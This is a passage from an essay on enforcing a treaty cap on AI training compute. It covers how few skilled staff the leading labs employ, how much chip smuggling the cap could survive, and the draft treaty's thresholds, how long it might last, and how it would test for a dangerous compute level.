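The shortage of skilled staff is a better-supported obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical people, partly by counting the names on their reports. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists 199 people, and the report on Google's Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Governments could keep track of a group that small and would probably notice if several dozen of them took unexplained jobs at once.

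These counts mostly describe people who advance the field, and copying published methods may take fewer and less gifted engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Barnett adds that tracking researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research. Even if such staff are few, they might not inform, and they would have to do so while the group was still gathering chips, because a 12-day run leaves little time for an investigation.

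### How wide the safety margin is

Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling that they believe is below the danger point for 2025 methods. Some evidence supports this. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. Barnett, writing in August 2026, still does not regard existing systems as catastrophically dangerous. This suggests that the ceiling left some margin of safety, but it doesn't show how much.

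The width determines how much smuggling the limit can survive. At 10^15 useful operations a second, a group that trained for a full year would need the following:

| Computing that yields a dangerous system | H100s needed | Cost at the 2025 price | Share of chips smuggled to China (median estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | $10 million | 0.05% |
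| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | $100 million | 0.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | $1 billion | 5% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 320,000 | $10 billion | 48% |

If 10^24 FLOP were enough, the limit would have to stop almost every cluster above the legal size. If it took 10^28, smuggling could continue at its recent rate without defeating the limit, as long as no one gathered about half of the smuggled chips. Even 32,000 H100s would draw more than 30 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot a site that uses that much power.

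Treaty proposals reflect this uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A training run on a thousand smuggled chips would reach the lowest limit in 12 days, the middle one in about four months and the highest in 32 years. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it leaves less room for error about where the danger starts.

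Not knowing the danger point also makes partial success more useful than it first appears. If the point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, a group that could manage 10^27 FLOP would have a 75% chance of passing it. Cutting the group's computing tenfold would lower the chance to 50%, while halving it would lower the chance only to about 67%.

### What delay is worth

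A limit that eventually fails may still gain time. If it has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years, 35% of lasting ten and 12% of lasting twenty. Prohibition and the Taliban's poppy ban both cut supply sharply for several years before part of the trade came back, which is some evidence that a leaky ban can hold for a while.

It is harder to judge whether the time would help. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and nobody has shown how long the safety research would take. Delay could also make a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. Under the draft, factories could go on making chips for permitted work, so a government that abandoned the treaty could start training on a larger stock of chips within days. The draft would allow the United States and China to cap chip production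 for this reason. Scher and colleagues think that if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### The number that nobody knows

Knowing the smallest amount of computing that can produce a dangerous system would settle much of this argument. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows this amount or can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

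Governments could look for the dangerous amount of computing by starting with smaller amounts and working up. The draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and each harmless result would be evidence that the amount used was safe with that model's training methods. But the draft allows only approved methods in that range, so governments would learn little from the tests about what a cheat could achieve with better ones. They would also have to repeat the tests as methods improved, and they could establish how much computing is dangerous only by training a system that turned out to be dangerous.
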